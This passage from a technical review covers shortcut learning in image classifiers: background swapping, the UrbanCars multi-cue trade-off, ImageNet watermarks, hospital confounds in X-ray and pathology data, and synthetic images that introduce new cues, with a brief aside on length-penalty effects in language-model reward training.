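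Roder and Schweighofer suspect that these techniques strengthen the bias towards the background. They rule out the explanation that the network had learned too little, because its validation accuracy was comparable to that of standard training. The cause may be that the techniques mix labels along with images. If a blended image is 60% waterbird on water and 40% landbird on land, its label is 60% "waterbird" and its background is 60% water, so the background still predicts the label. With CutMix, a rectangle that contains only forest still counts towards "landbird", which directly rewards the network for associating forest with landbirds.

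Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, analyse the difference mathematically. They consider data from several environments, such as wildlife cameras or hospitals, and divide the content of each example into four parts:

- the object itself;
- noise that has nothing to do with the label or the environment, such as which way an animal faces;
- features of the environment that help to predict the label everywhere, such as the habitat;
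- features of the environment that predict the label only in the training data, such as whether a camera happens to point at two trees or three.

While generic augmentation changes the noise, targeted augmentation replaces the features that predict the label only in the training data, without changing the object or the habitat.

Those features become misleading because the number of environments is limited. If one of three cameras takes most of the elephant photographs and has two trees in view, two trees will predict elephants. Taking a million more pictures with the same three cameras won't change that. In Gao and colleagues' linear model, generic augmentation with unlimited data produces exactly the same model as no augmentation. In their simulations with 5,000 examples, generic augmentation reduced the error by making individual examples harder to memorise. Targeted augmentation reduced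 it much more, unless there were a great many environments.

The results on real data were more mixed. In tests on wildlife pictures, tissue slides and bird recordings, several generic augmentations improved performance in new environments, but by less than the targeted ones did. Others, including Mixup and CutMix, sometimes made it worse.

### What has to go right when cutting and pasting

Targeted swapping works only if the developers already know which cue is the problem and can separate it from the object. Even a background is never separated perfectly, and leaving some of it around the object has a different effect from cutting off part of the object.

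Masks that were too large did less harm than masks that were too small on two datasets, even though a large mask can carry part of the old background, such as a rim of water around a waterbird, into the new image as a cue. On Waterbirds, masks that included every square touching the bird lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly, while masks that included only squares completely filled by the bird lowered it sharply. Nauen and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller version of ImageNet, where enlarged masks did little harm and shrunken masks quickly reduced accuracy.

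A mask that is too small probably does more harm than one that is slightly too large, because it can remove the beak or feet, which the network needs to recognise the bird, while the larger mask leaves in only a thin rim of water, a weak cue compared with a whole lake. Grid size matters for a similar reason. On Waterbirds, performance dropped sharply with 4-by-4 and 8-by-8 grids, which were too coarse. Grids finer than 16-by-16 brought modest gains, and only when there were enough marked images.

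Removing the original object from a background appears to matter far more than how realistically the hole is filled. Roder and Schweighofer found that their image generator beat simple substitutes, such as scrambled pixels or the average colour of the background, by only about two points in worst-group accuracy. In Nauen and colleagues' comparison, accuracy rose by 25.7 points when objects were pasted onto filled backgrounds instead of complete photographs. Those photographs still contained their own objects, so a picture labelled "dog" might also show a car.

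Softening the visible edges of pasted objects added only 0.1 points in the ImageNet comparison. If every training image has a swapped background, every object has a cut edge, so the edge doesn't help predict the class. It could become a cue if developers pasted objects from only some classes onto new backgrounds.

Nauen and colleagues also check for leftover context automatically. Their program makes up to three masks for each picture and scores them with six classifiers trained on ImageNet. A mask scores higher when the classifiers recognise the object on a plain grey background and fail to recognise its class from the filled background. This catches masks that leave part of the object behind. The score can also favour backgrounds with less typical scenery, because the classifiers use scenery to recognise objects.

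How the background is chosen matters less, provided the choice does not depend on the label. On Waterbirds without exceptions, choosing water and land backgrounds equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%, and choosing at random from all backgrounds, which include more land than water, gave 91.7%. Both methods give waterbirds and landbirds the same chance of a water background.

### When the background is real evidence

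Sometimes the background helps identify the object. *Context Augmentation for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dundar and Garcia-Dorado, 2017), an early study of background swapping, used only 500 training photographs, 50 for each of ten classes, with the objects cut out by hand. The photographs were only 96 by 96 pixels, and even people found some of the objects hard to recognise without their surroundings.

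A network trained on the original photographs classified 47.4% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Placing the objects on other backgrounds from the same class raised this to 54.4%, but using backgrounds from all classes raised it only to 48.5%. A network trained on backgrounds alone reached 31.3%, three times the rate expected from guessing. A classifier for ordinary photographs therefore loses useful information if it ignores the background, since ships, for example, are usually on water.

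Wildlife cameras are a harder case because the background is partly misleading and partly useful. The position of a particular tree is an accident of where someone put the camera, but the habitat is evidence of the species, especially when the animal is blurred or half hidden. African elephants, for example, don't live in Guatemalan forests. Gao and colleagues therefore pasted each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed its species. They similarly combined bird calls only with background noise from the same region, and compared both methods with unrestricted mixing.

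The scores below are macro F1 scores for cameras and microphones that were not in the training data. Macro F1 reflects both missed and false identifications for each species, averaged over species, and has a maximum of 100.

| Training data | Wildlife cameras | Bird recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Background from a suitable place | 36.5 | 37.8 |

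Keeping the habitat gave the best results, but even unrestricted mixing was clearly better than nothing. That is more favourable to full randomisation than Gao and colleagues' theory might suggest. In their linear model, randomising all features of the environment increases the expected error, relative to the best possible model, by

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\,\tau^2\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2$$

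Here τ²‖β_robust‖² is the part of the variation in the answer that comes from useful features of the environment, such as habitat, and γ² is the ratio of these features' variation between environments to their variation within one. With γ² = 10, the value in the simulations, the model loses ten elevenths of what those features could contribute, and adding more environments doesn't reduce the loss. But if the original model relies heavily on accidental features of the training environments, removing those can still be worth losing the useful features as well.

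Under the selective rule, a species photographed by only one camera stays on that camera's backgrounds, so the rule helps least for the species with the least varied data. The rule also leaves some correlation between background and label by design, which is sensible for a survey of wild animals in their usual ranges but not for a system meant to detect an invasive species in a new place.

### When the cue is on the object

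Swapping backgrounds has no effect on a cue that belongs to the object, as Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge. In the celebrity portraits, for example, no mask could separate hair colour from gender and leave a usable photograph.

Targeted augmentation is still possible if developers know how to vary the cue within the image. Gao and colleagues did this for a classifier that detects tumours in microscope slides of lymph tissue. Hospitals stain their slides slightly differently, and in the training data, from three hospitals, colour was spuriously linked to tumours. The stain covers the tumour cells and everything around them, so there is no background to swap. Instead, the researchers randomly varied the strength of the two dyes in each image, which changes its colour but preserves the shapes of the cells. Accuracy at hospitals outside the training data was 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for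 the best other method they tested.

This worked because the researchers knew, from how laboratories prepare slides, that stain colour was a problem and cell shape was not. An outline could not have separated the two. A developer who has not identified the cue does not know which operation to apply, and a classifier that passes every background test may still depend on the object's colour or texture.

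## When weakening one cue increases reliance on another

If another unintended cue still predicts the label once the backgrounds vary, premise 3 fails, and the retrained model may rely on that cue instead. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to measure this shift in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022).

The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each picture shows a car in the middle of a scene with a second object to its right. In the training set, urban cars usually appear in places like alleys, beside a fire hydrant or a stop sign, while country cars usually appear in places like forest roads, beside a cow or a horse. The background and the object each match the car's label 95% of the time, independently of each other. The test set contains every combination of car type, background and object equally often.

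Suppose a developer balances the backgrounds, so that both kinds of car appear equally often in town and country. A rule that uses only the background then falls from 95% correct to 50%, but a rule that uses only the nearby object is still right 95% of the time. Before balancing, each cue alone carried 0.71 bits of information about the type of car, and the two together carried 0.88 bits. Balancing the backgrounds therefore removes only 0.17 bits.

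Li and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with standard training reached 97.6% accuracy when they weighted each group by its share of the training data. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower on pictures where only the background did not match the label, and 11.2 points lower where only the object did not match. Where neither matched, accuracy was 69.2 points lower, at 28.4%, which is well below chance.

The joint loss is much larger than the sum of the other two (26.5 points) because the cues combine somewhat like votes. If only the background is misleading, the object and the shape of the car can usually outweigh it. If both the background and the object are misleading, the shape has to outweigh them together. Training also does little to encourage this, since only about 10 of the 4,000 pictures in each class have both cues misleading.

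### Balancing one cue at a time

The simplest way to balance a dataset is to discard pictures until every group is the same size. Li and colleagues did this using labels for the background, the object, or both. They also tried keeping all the pictures and training a separate classifier for each value of the cue, on top of shared layers. When the cue is the background, each classifier is trained only on pictures with the same kind of background, so the background can't help it tell the cars apart.

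In the table, ordinary accuracy is the average across groups, weighted by each group's share of the training data. Each gap is how many percentage points accuracy drops on pictures where the cue disagrees with the label. A negative gap means accuracy was higher on those pictures.

| Training | Cue balanced | Ordinary accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
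| Standard | none | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Discarding pictures | background | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Discarding pictures | object | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Discarding pictures | both | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Separate classifiers | background | 94.7 | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Separate classifiers | object | 94.2 | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Separate classifiers | both | 89.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

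Balancing by background closed the background gap but widened the object gap from 11.3 to 36.4 points, and balancing by object widened the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points. (These starting values differ slightly from the first row because the researchers used only the balanced cue's labels to decide when to stop training.) Putting extra weight on the worst-performing group and retraining only the last layer also widened the gap for whichever cue had no labels.

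Discarding pictures probably has some of its effect simply by reducing the amount of data. Balancing the groups by background leaves about 800 of the 8,000 training pictures, and balancing them by both cues leaves about 80, which would explain why ordinary accuracy fell to 71.1%. A network trained on few cars may not learn their shapes well, which leaves it little to use except the remaining cue. But the gaps also widened with separate classifiers, which keep all 8,000 pictures, so lost data can't be the whole explanation.

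When the researchers used labels for both cues, separate classifiers nearly eliminated all three gaps but lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.6 points. Even with these labels, retraining only the last layer on balanced data left a gap of 45.2 points when both cues disagreed.

### Why the other gap widens

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows in a simple linear model that the object gap can widen while the weight on the object stays exactly the same. The wider gap in these results therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model turns to the object once the background stops working.

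In this model, each cue agrees with the label with some probability ρ, independently of the other cues once the label is fixed. With unlimited data, a standard linear classifier (logistic regression) gives each cue the weight

$$s=\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The same formula gives the intended feature its weight. For any picture, the classifier adds the weights of everything that points to the right answer and subtracts the weights of everything that points to the wrong one. The classifier is correct if the total is positive. A randomised cue has ρ = 0.5, so its weight is zero.

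In UrbanCars, both cues have ρ = 0.95 and therefore a weight of 2.94. Suppose, for illustration, that the shape of the car points to the right answer 90% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.20. The totals for pictures where the shape is a correct guide are then:

| Misleading cues | Before | After randomising the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.09 | 5.14 |
| Background only | 2.20 | 5.14 |
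| Object only | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Both | −3.69 | −0.75 |

The prediction in the third row changes from right to wrong, although the object's weight is 2.94 in both columns. Before the change, a typical background cancelled out the misleading object. It no longer does, which Alavi calls a loss of accidental support.

This model also implies that once the background has no influence, its agreement with the label should not affect accuracy. The UrbanCars results fit this closely. After balancing by background, accuracy fell by 36.4 points when only the object disagreed with the label and by 35.8 when both the object and the background did. With separate classifiers, it fell by 27.0 and 25.2 points.

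Lost support may not fully explain the result. After the researchers balanced by object and discarded the surplus pictures, accuracy where both cues disagreed rose only from 28.8% to 30.7%. Removing the influence of one of the two misleading cues should have helped more, as it did with separate classifiers, which reached 58.4%. So the network trained on 800 pictures probably gave the background more weight relative to the shape of the car, either because it used the background more or because it had learned less about cars.

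Alavi's model gives a more encouraging result for the worst case. The total is always lowest for pictures in which every remaining cue is misleading, and randomising another cue can only raise that minimum. Developers may not need to randomise all the cues, because the intended feature only has to outweigh those that are left. In UrbanCars, the car's shape would have to be a correct guide in more than 99.7% of pictures to outweigh both cues, but in just over 95% to outweigh one.

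Li and colleagues' results are also consistent with this. In all eight of their tests with labels for a single cue, accuracy where both cues disagreed with the class was higher than with standard training, even though the gap for the other cue widened. The guarantee doesn't cover every kind of augmentation. CutMix reduced the object gap to 4.8 points but tripled the background gap to 45.0, and the loss when both cues disagreed with the class grew to 86.5. The rectangle it pastes can easily cover the small object, while some of the background nearly always remains visible, so CutMix may have made the background the more dependable cue.

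### Tests with more cues

Alavi also tested the theory on image networks. In one experiment, networks learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the label in 95% of pictures. Alavi trained networks with every possible combination of these cues randomised.

Worst-group accuracy rose from zero with no cues randomised to 70.9% with all four randomised. But randomising one more cue lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points on groups where that cue had pointed to the right answer and another cue was still misleading. In a version with eight cues, randomising four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only cues from the other four were misleading.

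Contrary to one prediction, randomising another cue reduced accuracy by 8.5 points on pictures whose misleading cues had all been randomised already. Alavi attributes the drop to animals that the network had been able to classify correctly only with the help of the remaining cues.

The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, which added a semi-transparent watermark to Waterbirds as a second cue. The watermark matched the label 90% of the time, and the background matched it 95% of the time. The network was pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy is in per cent.

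| Randomised cue | Only watermark misleading | Only background misleading | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 91.9 | 66.5 |
| Background | 93.5 | – | 93.4 |
| Watermark | – | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

Randomising the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on images with a misleading watermark, but it raised worst-group accuracy by 26.9 points. For most purposes, the gain outweighs the loss. The network could probably recognise these birds fairly well without the cues, so losing one cue rarely changed its prediction.

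### Whether the trade is worth making

Worst-group accuracy gives a rare combination of misleading cues the same weight as a common one. In practice, the value of balancing the data depends on which cues change when the model goes into use. Balancing by background should help if the backgrounds change but the nearby objects don't, but it may do harm if the objects change instead.

Li and colleagues report figures for UrbanCars that are detailed enough to estimate both outcomes. The table below gives the estimated accuracies in per cent. In it, a cue that changes agrees with the label half the time, and a cue that doesn't change still agrees 95% of the time.

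| What changes in use | Standard training | Balanced by background, pictures discarded | Balanced by background, separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds | 90 | 92 | 95 |
| Nearby objects | 91 | 75 | 82 |
| Both | 75 | 75 | 83 |

If only the objects change, balancing by background makes the classifier worse, by 16 points when pictures are discarded and by 9 when they are not. If both change, discarding pictures brings almost no benefit, because the better results on unusual backgrounds roughly cancel the worse results on unusual objects. A developer who balances one cue is therefore assuming that this cue is the unstable one. That is often reasonable, because developers tend to notice a cue after it has caused errors.

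### Looking for the cue in the model's mistakes

Some methods try to work without cue labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, finds the training pictures it gets wrong, and repeats those pictures many times when training a second network. This is a form of resampling that treats early mistakes as likely exceptions to the shortcut.

On UrbanCars, the cue this weakens depends on when the first network stops training. After one pass through the data, its predictions on the balanced validation set matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When JTT used the mistakes from one pass, the second network had a background gap of 8.1 points and an object gap of 13.3. When it used the mistakes from two passes, the gaps were 23.3 and 5.3. Compared with standard training, the object gap was wider in the first case and the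 background gap was wider in the second.

Alavi repeated the test on a rebuilt version of UrbanCars. JTT again narrowed the background gap, from 8.3 to 1.2 points, and widened the object gap, from 10.1 to 16.4. This supports the original result, although the object gap varied considerably across the three runs (standard deviation 4.7 points).

ShortcutProbe avoided widening the gap for the second cue on UrbanCars. It searches a trained network's internal features for signs of shortcuts and then retrains the last layer. This kept all the gaps below 3.5 points without using labels for either cue. But ShortcutProbe did no better than standard training on two hard versions of the dog dataset Spawrious, so it may not find the cues in other datasets.

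### Watermarks on ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for several cues in ImageNet. They found that many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one.

To test whether models use a watermark as a cue for cartons, researchers created ImageNet-W by adding a similar semi-transparent watermark to every validation picture. ResNet-50's accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Every model tested, including those trained on far larger datasets, lost accuracy overall and gained accuracy on cartons. The models therefore do use the watermark, a cue that came from ordinary web photographs.

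The evidence that weakening another cue increases reliance on the watermark is much weaker. For this comparison, the researchers retrained only the last layer of ResNet-50. The carton gap below is the number of points gained on cartons when the watermark is added, and the watermark gap is the number lost over all classes. The background gap is the one Xiao and colleagues measured between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

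| Training of the last layer | Carton gap | Watermark gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 | 25.40 | 5.19 |
| With varied backgrounds | 36 | 25.01 | 4.67 |
| With altered textures | 36 | 25.93 | 5.66 |
| With random watermarks | 14 | 5.78 | 5.34 |

Varying the backgrounds raised the carton gap from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so each picture counts for 2 points and the increase comes from three pictures. Augmentations that don't target the background raised the gap by similar amounts, to 34 points with Mixup and 38 with AugMix, which combines several general distortions.

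Across all classes, the accuracy lost to the watermark fell slightly when the backgrounds varied, by 0.39 points, or about 195 of the 50,000 validation pictures. This measure is also imperfect, because a watermark can hide part of an object. But together, the two measures give no good reason to think that varied backgrounds made the network rely more on watermarks.

The test was also mild, because varying the backgrounds reduced the background gap by only half a point, leaving little reliance to move elsewhere. Random watermarks reduced the watermark gap much more, from 25.40 to 5.78 points, and the background gap barely changed. Weakening one cue did not noticeably strengthen another here, but the watermark marks only one class in a thousand, so it was of little use for classifying the rest.

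In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added watermarks to ImageNet-9 training pictures. Networks trained with both background and watermark cues generally performed between those trained with only one of them. The researchers infer that removing a weak cue could make a model rely more on a strong one. That is plausible, but the experiments added cues rather than removing them.

### A similar effect in language models

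A model can also shift from one cue to another when developers change what they reward. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. Reward models tend to give long answers higher scores, whether or not those answers are better. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tried to correct this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) by subtracting a penalty for length while training a small Llama model.

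The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its score on a multiple-choice test hardly changed. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

The comparison with UrbanCars is loose because the researchers changed the reward, not the training examples, but the practical difficulty is the same. A developer who measured only answer length would have considered the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published methods for correcting biases in this kind of training reported enough evidence to tell whether the bias had disappeared or moved to another feature.

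### Changing several cues together

According to Li and colleagues, simply mixing augmentations to vary all the known cues at once can cause problems, because one augmentation may work against another. For example, repainting a picture's textures can make the watermark more visible.

Their solution, the last-layer ensemble, gives each augmentation its own last layer on top of shared lower layers. One is trained on pictures with altered backgrounds, another on pictures with altered objects, and another on the originals. A separate classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture most resembles, and the ensemble weights the last layers' predictions accordingly.

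On UrbanCars, the ensemble reduced the background gap to 2.1 points, the object gap to 2.7 and the joint gap to 5.9, with an ordinary accuracy of 96.7%. On ImageNet, it reduced the carton gap to 10 points, the watermark gap to 6.18 and the background gap to 3.82, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.14 points. A single last layer trained on all the augmented pictures did nearly as well on the watermark gap (6.71) but reduced the background gap only to 5.08. So the ensemble helped, but most of the reduction in the watermark gap came from varying the watermarks.

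UrbanCars also proved difficult in independent comparisons. *BAdd* (2024) found that only the last-layer ensemble, among the existing methods tested, handled both cues. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a software framework for comparing such methods, reports that many of them struggle when a dataset has more than one cue.

Developers may not need an ensemble if they can edit each cue cleanly. Alavi trained a single network on pictures in which both the background and the object were random, and also trained it to give similar answers before and after an edit. The background gap was 0.5 points, the object gap 2.1 and the joint gap −0.5, and ordinary accuracy was 97.3%. These results are better than the ensemble's, although the rebuilt dataset was slightly easier. This approach also avoided the large loss of accuracy caused by discarding pictures.

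Exact edits were possible because UrbanCars pictures consist of separate layers. When Alavi used an image generator to make the edits instead, worst-group accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 94.1% for exact edits and 20.0% for standard training. The generator rarely damaged the car but often failed to change the cue, in which case premise 2 fails whether or not premise 3 holds.

Like background swapping, these remedies all depend on knowing what to vary. The last-layer ensemble doesn't need a label for the background or object in each picture, but its designers must know which cues exist and have an augmentation for each. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) describes a method that suppresses several cues inside the network instead of editing the pictures, but it needs a label for every cue during training.

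People may also label the wrong cues as suspicious. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* that the features a model prefers can depend on its design and even on its random starting values, so it may not use the cue that people have labelled.

Alavi's program partly addresses this by comparing pictures that are difficult for a classifier with pictures it classifies confidently. A language model turns the differences into a list of possible cues, and the program edits each cue in the pictures to test whether the classifier's answers change. On UrbanCars, this correctly identified both cues, the background and the nearby object. But for the 94.1% result, the program chose from a short list of exact edits that already included the right ones. On the celebrity portraits, where no such list exists, its worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% of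 standard training.

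## When added data bring a new spurious correlation

The spurious cues in UrbanCars and ImageNet were in the original data, but adding data can also create a new cue. When a developer combines two sources that look different and contain different proportions of each label, the source itself becomes a cue, as with the pooled robot recordings. The second source may be another hospital or an image generator.

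### Adding a second hospital

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often adding a second hospital's data does harm. They used 100,000 to 243,000 chest X-rays from each of four hospitals and nine yes-or-no labels, such as "pneumonia" and "no finding". For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's. Four starting hospitals, three possible additions to each and nine labels gave 108 comparisons.

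They tested both networks on new X-rays from both hospitals, in four groups defined by hospital and diagnosis. The network trained on both hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy in 47 of the comparisons, or 43%, even though this test should have favoured it. Some of the benefit in the other comparisons came from having more images. When the researchers cut the combined training set to the size of the original one, adding the second hospital did harm in 51% of comparisons.

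Compton and colleagues attribute the losses to differences in how common each disease is. In the dataset called MIMIC, 6.82% of the X-rays are labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.31% in the one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Combining 10,000 images from each would give:

| Source | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 682 | 9,318 |
| NIH | 131 | 9,869 |

About 84% of the pneumonia cases now come from MIMIC, but only 49% of the other images do. The hospital is still a weak cue on its own, with only about 0.015 bits of information about the diagnosis, and "no pneumonia" remains the better guess at both hospitals. But if two X-rays show equally ambiguous signs, the odds of pneumonia are 5.5 times as high for the one from MIMIC, so the hospital can change the best guess in a doubtful case.

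Using that information is reasonable if the goal is average accuracy at these two hospitals and the disease rates stay the same. An earlier study by Zech and colleagues found that training on two hospitals improved average accuracy on a test set drawn from both. But accuracy is worse for patients who don't fit the pattern, such as those with pneumonia at the hospital where it is rare.

### Evidence that the network uses the hospital

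To check whether the networks used the hospital as a cue, the researchers divided the test images by whether a simple rule would classify them correctly. The rule predicts disease for every image from the hospital where it is more common and no disease for every image from the other. In the pneumonia example, the rule correctly classifies sick patients from MIMIC and healthy ones from NIH, and misclassifies everyone else. A network that relies on the hospital should improve on the images the rule gets right and get worse on the rest. This happened in 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell.

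Worst-group accuracy may also have fallen for another reason. Adding a hospital with little pneumonia makes the disease rarer in the overall training set, so a network may predict it less often everywhere, even if it can't tell the hospitals apart. But each of the two sets contains sick patients from one hospital and healthy patients from the other, so a general shift should affect both in much the same way. It doesn't easily explain why one improved while the other got worse.

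The hospital is also easy to recognise. A simple linear classifier could identify it almost perfectly from the internal features of networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals those networks had never seen. The same features gave only 70% to 80% accuracy in detecting disease. Another network was given only an 8-by-8-pixel square from the centre of each X-ray and still identified which of the four hospitals the X-ray came from with 73% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Covering a metal token or cropping the edges therefore wouldn't hide the source.

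The harm varied with the disease. Adding a hospital's data nearly always improved results for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but often worsened them for pneumonia, even though the rates of both diseases differ greatly between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that this is because cardiomegaly is easier to see, so the network relies less on signs of which hospital an image came from. Differences in labelling between the hospitals' datasets could also contribute.

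### Balancing the hospitals

The obvious remedy is to make the disease equally common in both sources. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate. In the pneumonia example, this would remove about four-fifths of the added data, because the NIH sample would keep its 131 cases but only about 1,790 of its 9,869 other images.

Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had done harm, but training on the balanced data from both hospitals beat training on one hospital's data in only 33 of those. Where the second hospital's data had already helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 comparisons, probably because it discarded useful images.

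These figures may overstate how much of the improvement came from removing the hospital cue. Balancing in this way also makes the disease more common in the combined training set, which by itself tends to make a network predict it more often.

Besides losing data, balancing can fail when the network can't reliably tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose a faint haze can come either from disease or from one hospital's scanner. Even if both hospitals have the same disease rate, the haze is stronger evidence of disease at the hospital whose scanner doesn't cause it. A network that can recognise the hospital with certainty can allow for this. If it can only guess, its diagnosis will depend partly on that guess. Compton and colleagues draw on a theoretical result of this kind, and note that balancing failed most often for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), where the network's features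 identified the hospital least reliably, at 93% compared with 99%. One disease is weak evidence for this explanation, but the failure does show that removing the overall correlation between hospital and label may not be enough.

### Choosing which hospital to add

A developer who can't balance the data may still be able to choose where added data come from. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied this choice with records from 12 intensive-care hospitals, using 1,500 patients from each to train models that predict death. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. Adding one hospital's records raised the AUC at a second hospital by 0.08 but lowered it at a third by 0.01.

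To predict which additions would help, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart and used its confidence as a measure of the distance between the hospitals. At one hospital, adding data from the three closest hospitals by this measure raised the AUC of a logistic regression model from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. The measure is only a rough guide. When a model trained at one hospital was tested at another, the correlation between distance and the change in AUC was −0.30. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not correlate significantly with that change.

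This advice conflicts with diversification, because adding data from the most similar hospitals helped most. But Shen and colleagues tested only on patients from the original hospital, whereas developers usually diversify data so that the model will work elsewhere. The effect on the worst-performing patient subgroup was also inconsistent. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the subgroup's accuracy from 58% to 83% at one hospital and lowered it from 75% to 50% at another, probably because the subgroups were small.

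Shen and colleagues attribute the losses to differences between the hospitals' data rather than to a hospital shortcut, but their tests would have had difficulty detecting such a shortcut. If a model adds the same amount of risk for every patient at a hospital, the order of the patients within that hospital doesn't change, so that hospital's AUC doesn't change either.

### The same problem in tissue slides

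Microscope slides also differ from hospital to hospital, for example in the staining that Gao and colleagues randomised. Many developers now build classifiers on pathology foundation models, which are large networks already trained on huge numbers of slides. The variety in that earlier training has not stopped the models from picking up differences between hospitals. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, tested 20 such models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found that all of them still picked up these differences.

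According to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that took part in the study, the hospital a slide came from could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital whose training slides were mostly healthy. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found a similar pattern in ten models. When a classifier mistook one type of cancer for another, the cause was typically images of that other type from the same centre.

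In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on slides from two hospitals and varied the correlation between hospital and diagnosis from none to the strongest possible. The test slides never had this correlation. For most combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell substantially as the correlation in the training slides grew. Every training set had the same number of slides, so the harm came from how the diagnoses were divided between the hospitals.

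The researchers also tried ComBat, a standard statistical correction that removes each hospital's typical shift and scale from the features. It lowered the overall score, which combines accuracy across all levels of correlation, in 34 of 48 configurations. The correction may also have removed information about the disease.

BIFOLD reports that larger foundation models trained on more diverse slides were among the least affected. This is compatible with the X-ray results, because a model that learns general features without diagnoses has no labels that could correlate with the hospital. The correlation can arise later, when a developer trains a classifier on labelled slides.

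A newer approach trains the foundation model to represent tissue similarly despite differences in stain and scanner. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), this raised every tested model's robustness index, which measures whether the model groups images by biology or by hospital. The increases ranged from 0.048 to 0.366, and most models reached about 0.9. This training can therefore weaken the hospital-specific signal considerably, but even with a higher index, a classifier may still rely on what remains.

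### Generated images as a second source

A developer who can't find a suitable second hospital can instead ask an image generator for exactly the missing combinations. But generated images differ slightly from photographs, and *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) shows how a model can learn to use that difference as a cue.

Suppose a developer has 100 real waterbirds and 100 real landbirds, with 95 of each on the matching background. Generating 90 waterbirds on land and 90 landbirds on water brings all four groups to 95:

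| Group | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 95 | 0 |
| Landbirds on water | 5 | 90 |
| Waterbirds on land | 5 | 90 |
| Waterbirds on water | 95 | 0 |

The background alone no longer predicts the bird, and neither does the source, because each class has 90 synthetic pictures. But the two together predict it well. A synthetic picture with water always shows a landbird, while a real picture with water shows a waterbird 95% of the time. A rule that predicts the bird matching the background in real pictures, and the other bird in synthetic ones, is right on 370 of the 380 pictures, or 97.4%, compared with 95% for the old background rule on the original set.

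A developer who checked the background and the source separately would find no correlation. Because all the pictures in use are real, a model that had learned the combined rule would behave as it did before the new data were added.

Another approach is to add a balanced synthetic set, with, for example, 45 pictures in each of the four groups. The table compares the two approaches in bits of information about the type of bird.

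| Training set | Background alone | Source alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 real pictures | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| With 180 synthetic pictures in the small groups | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| With a balanced set of 180 synthetic pictures | 0.17 | 0 | 0.38 |

Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding synthetic pictures can never remove this kind of correlation completely. Let *Y* be the class, *B* the background and *G* the source, real or synthetic. If one background is more common than another in one class and less common in a second class, then every dataset made by adding synthetic pictures satisfies

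$$P(Y\mid B,G)\neq P(Y)$$

Adding synthetic pictures doesn't change the real ones, so the background still predicts the class among the real pictures as well as before. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if the developer also discards or reweights real pictures.

The theorem also doesn't show that the synthetic pictures have created a new correlation. With the balanced set, the remaining correlation is the old one among the real pictures. Only filling the small groups creates a new one, between "synthetic and water" and "landbird". The theorem concerns only the data, so it doesn't prove that a model will use the combination.

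### Whether models use the mark

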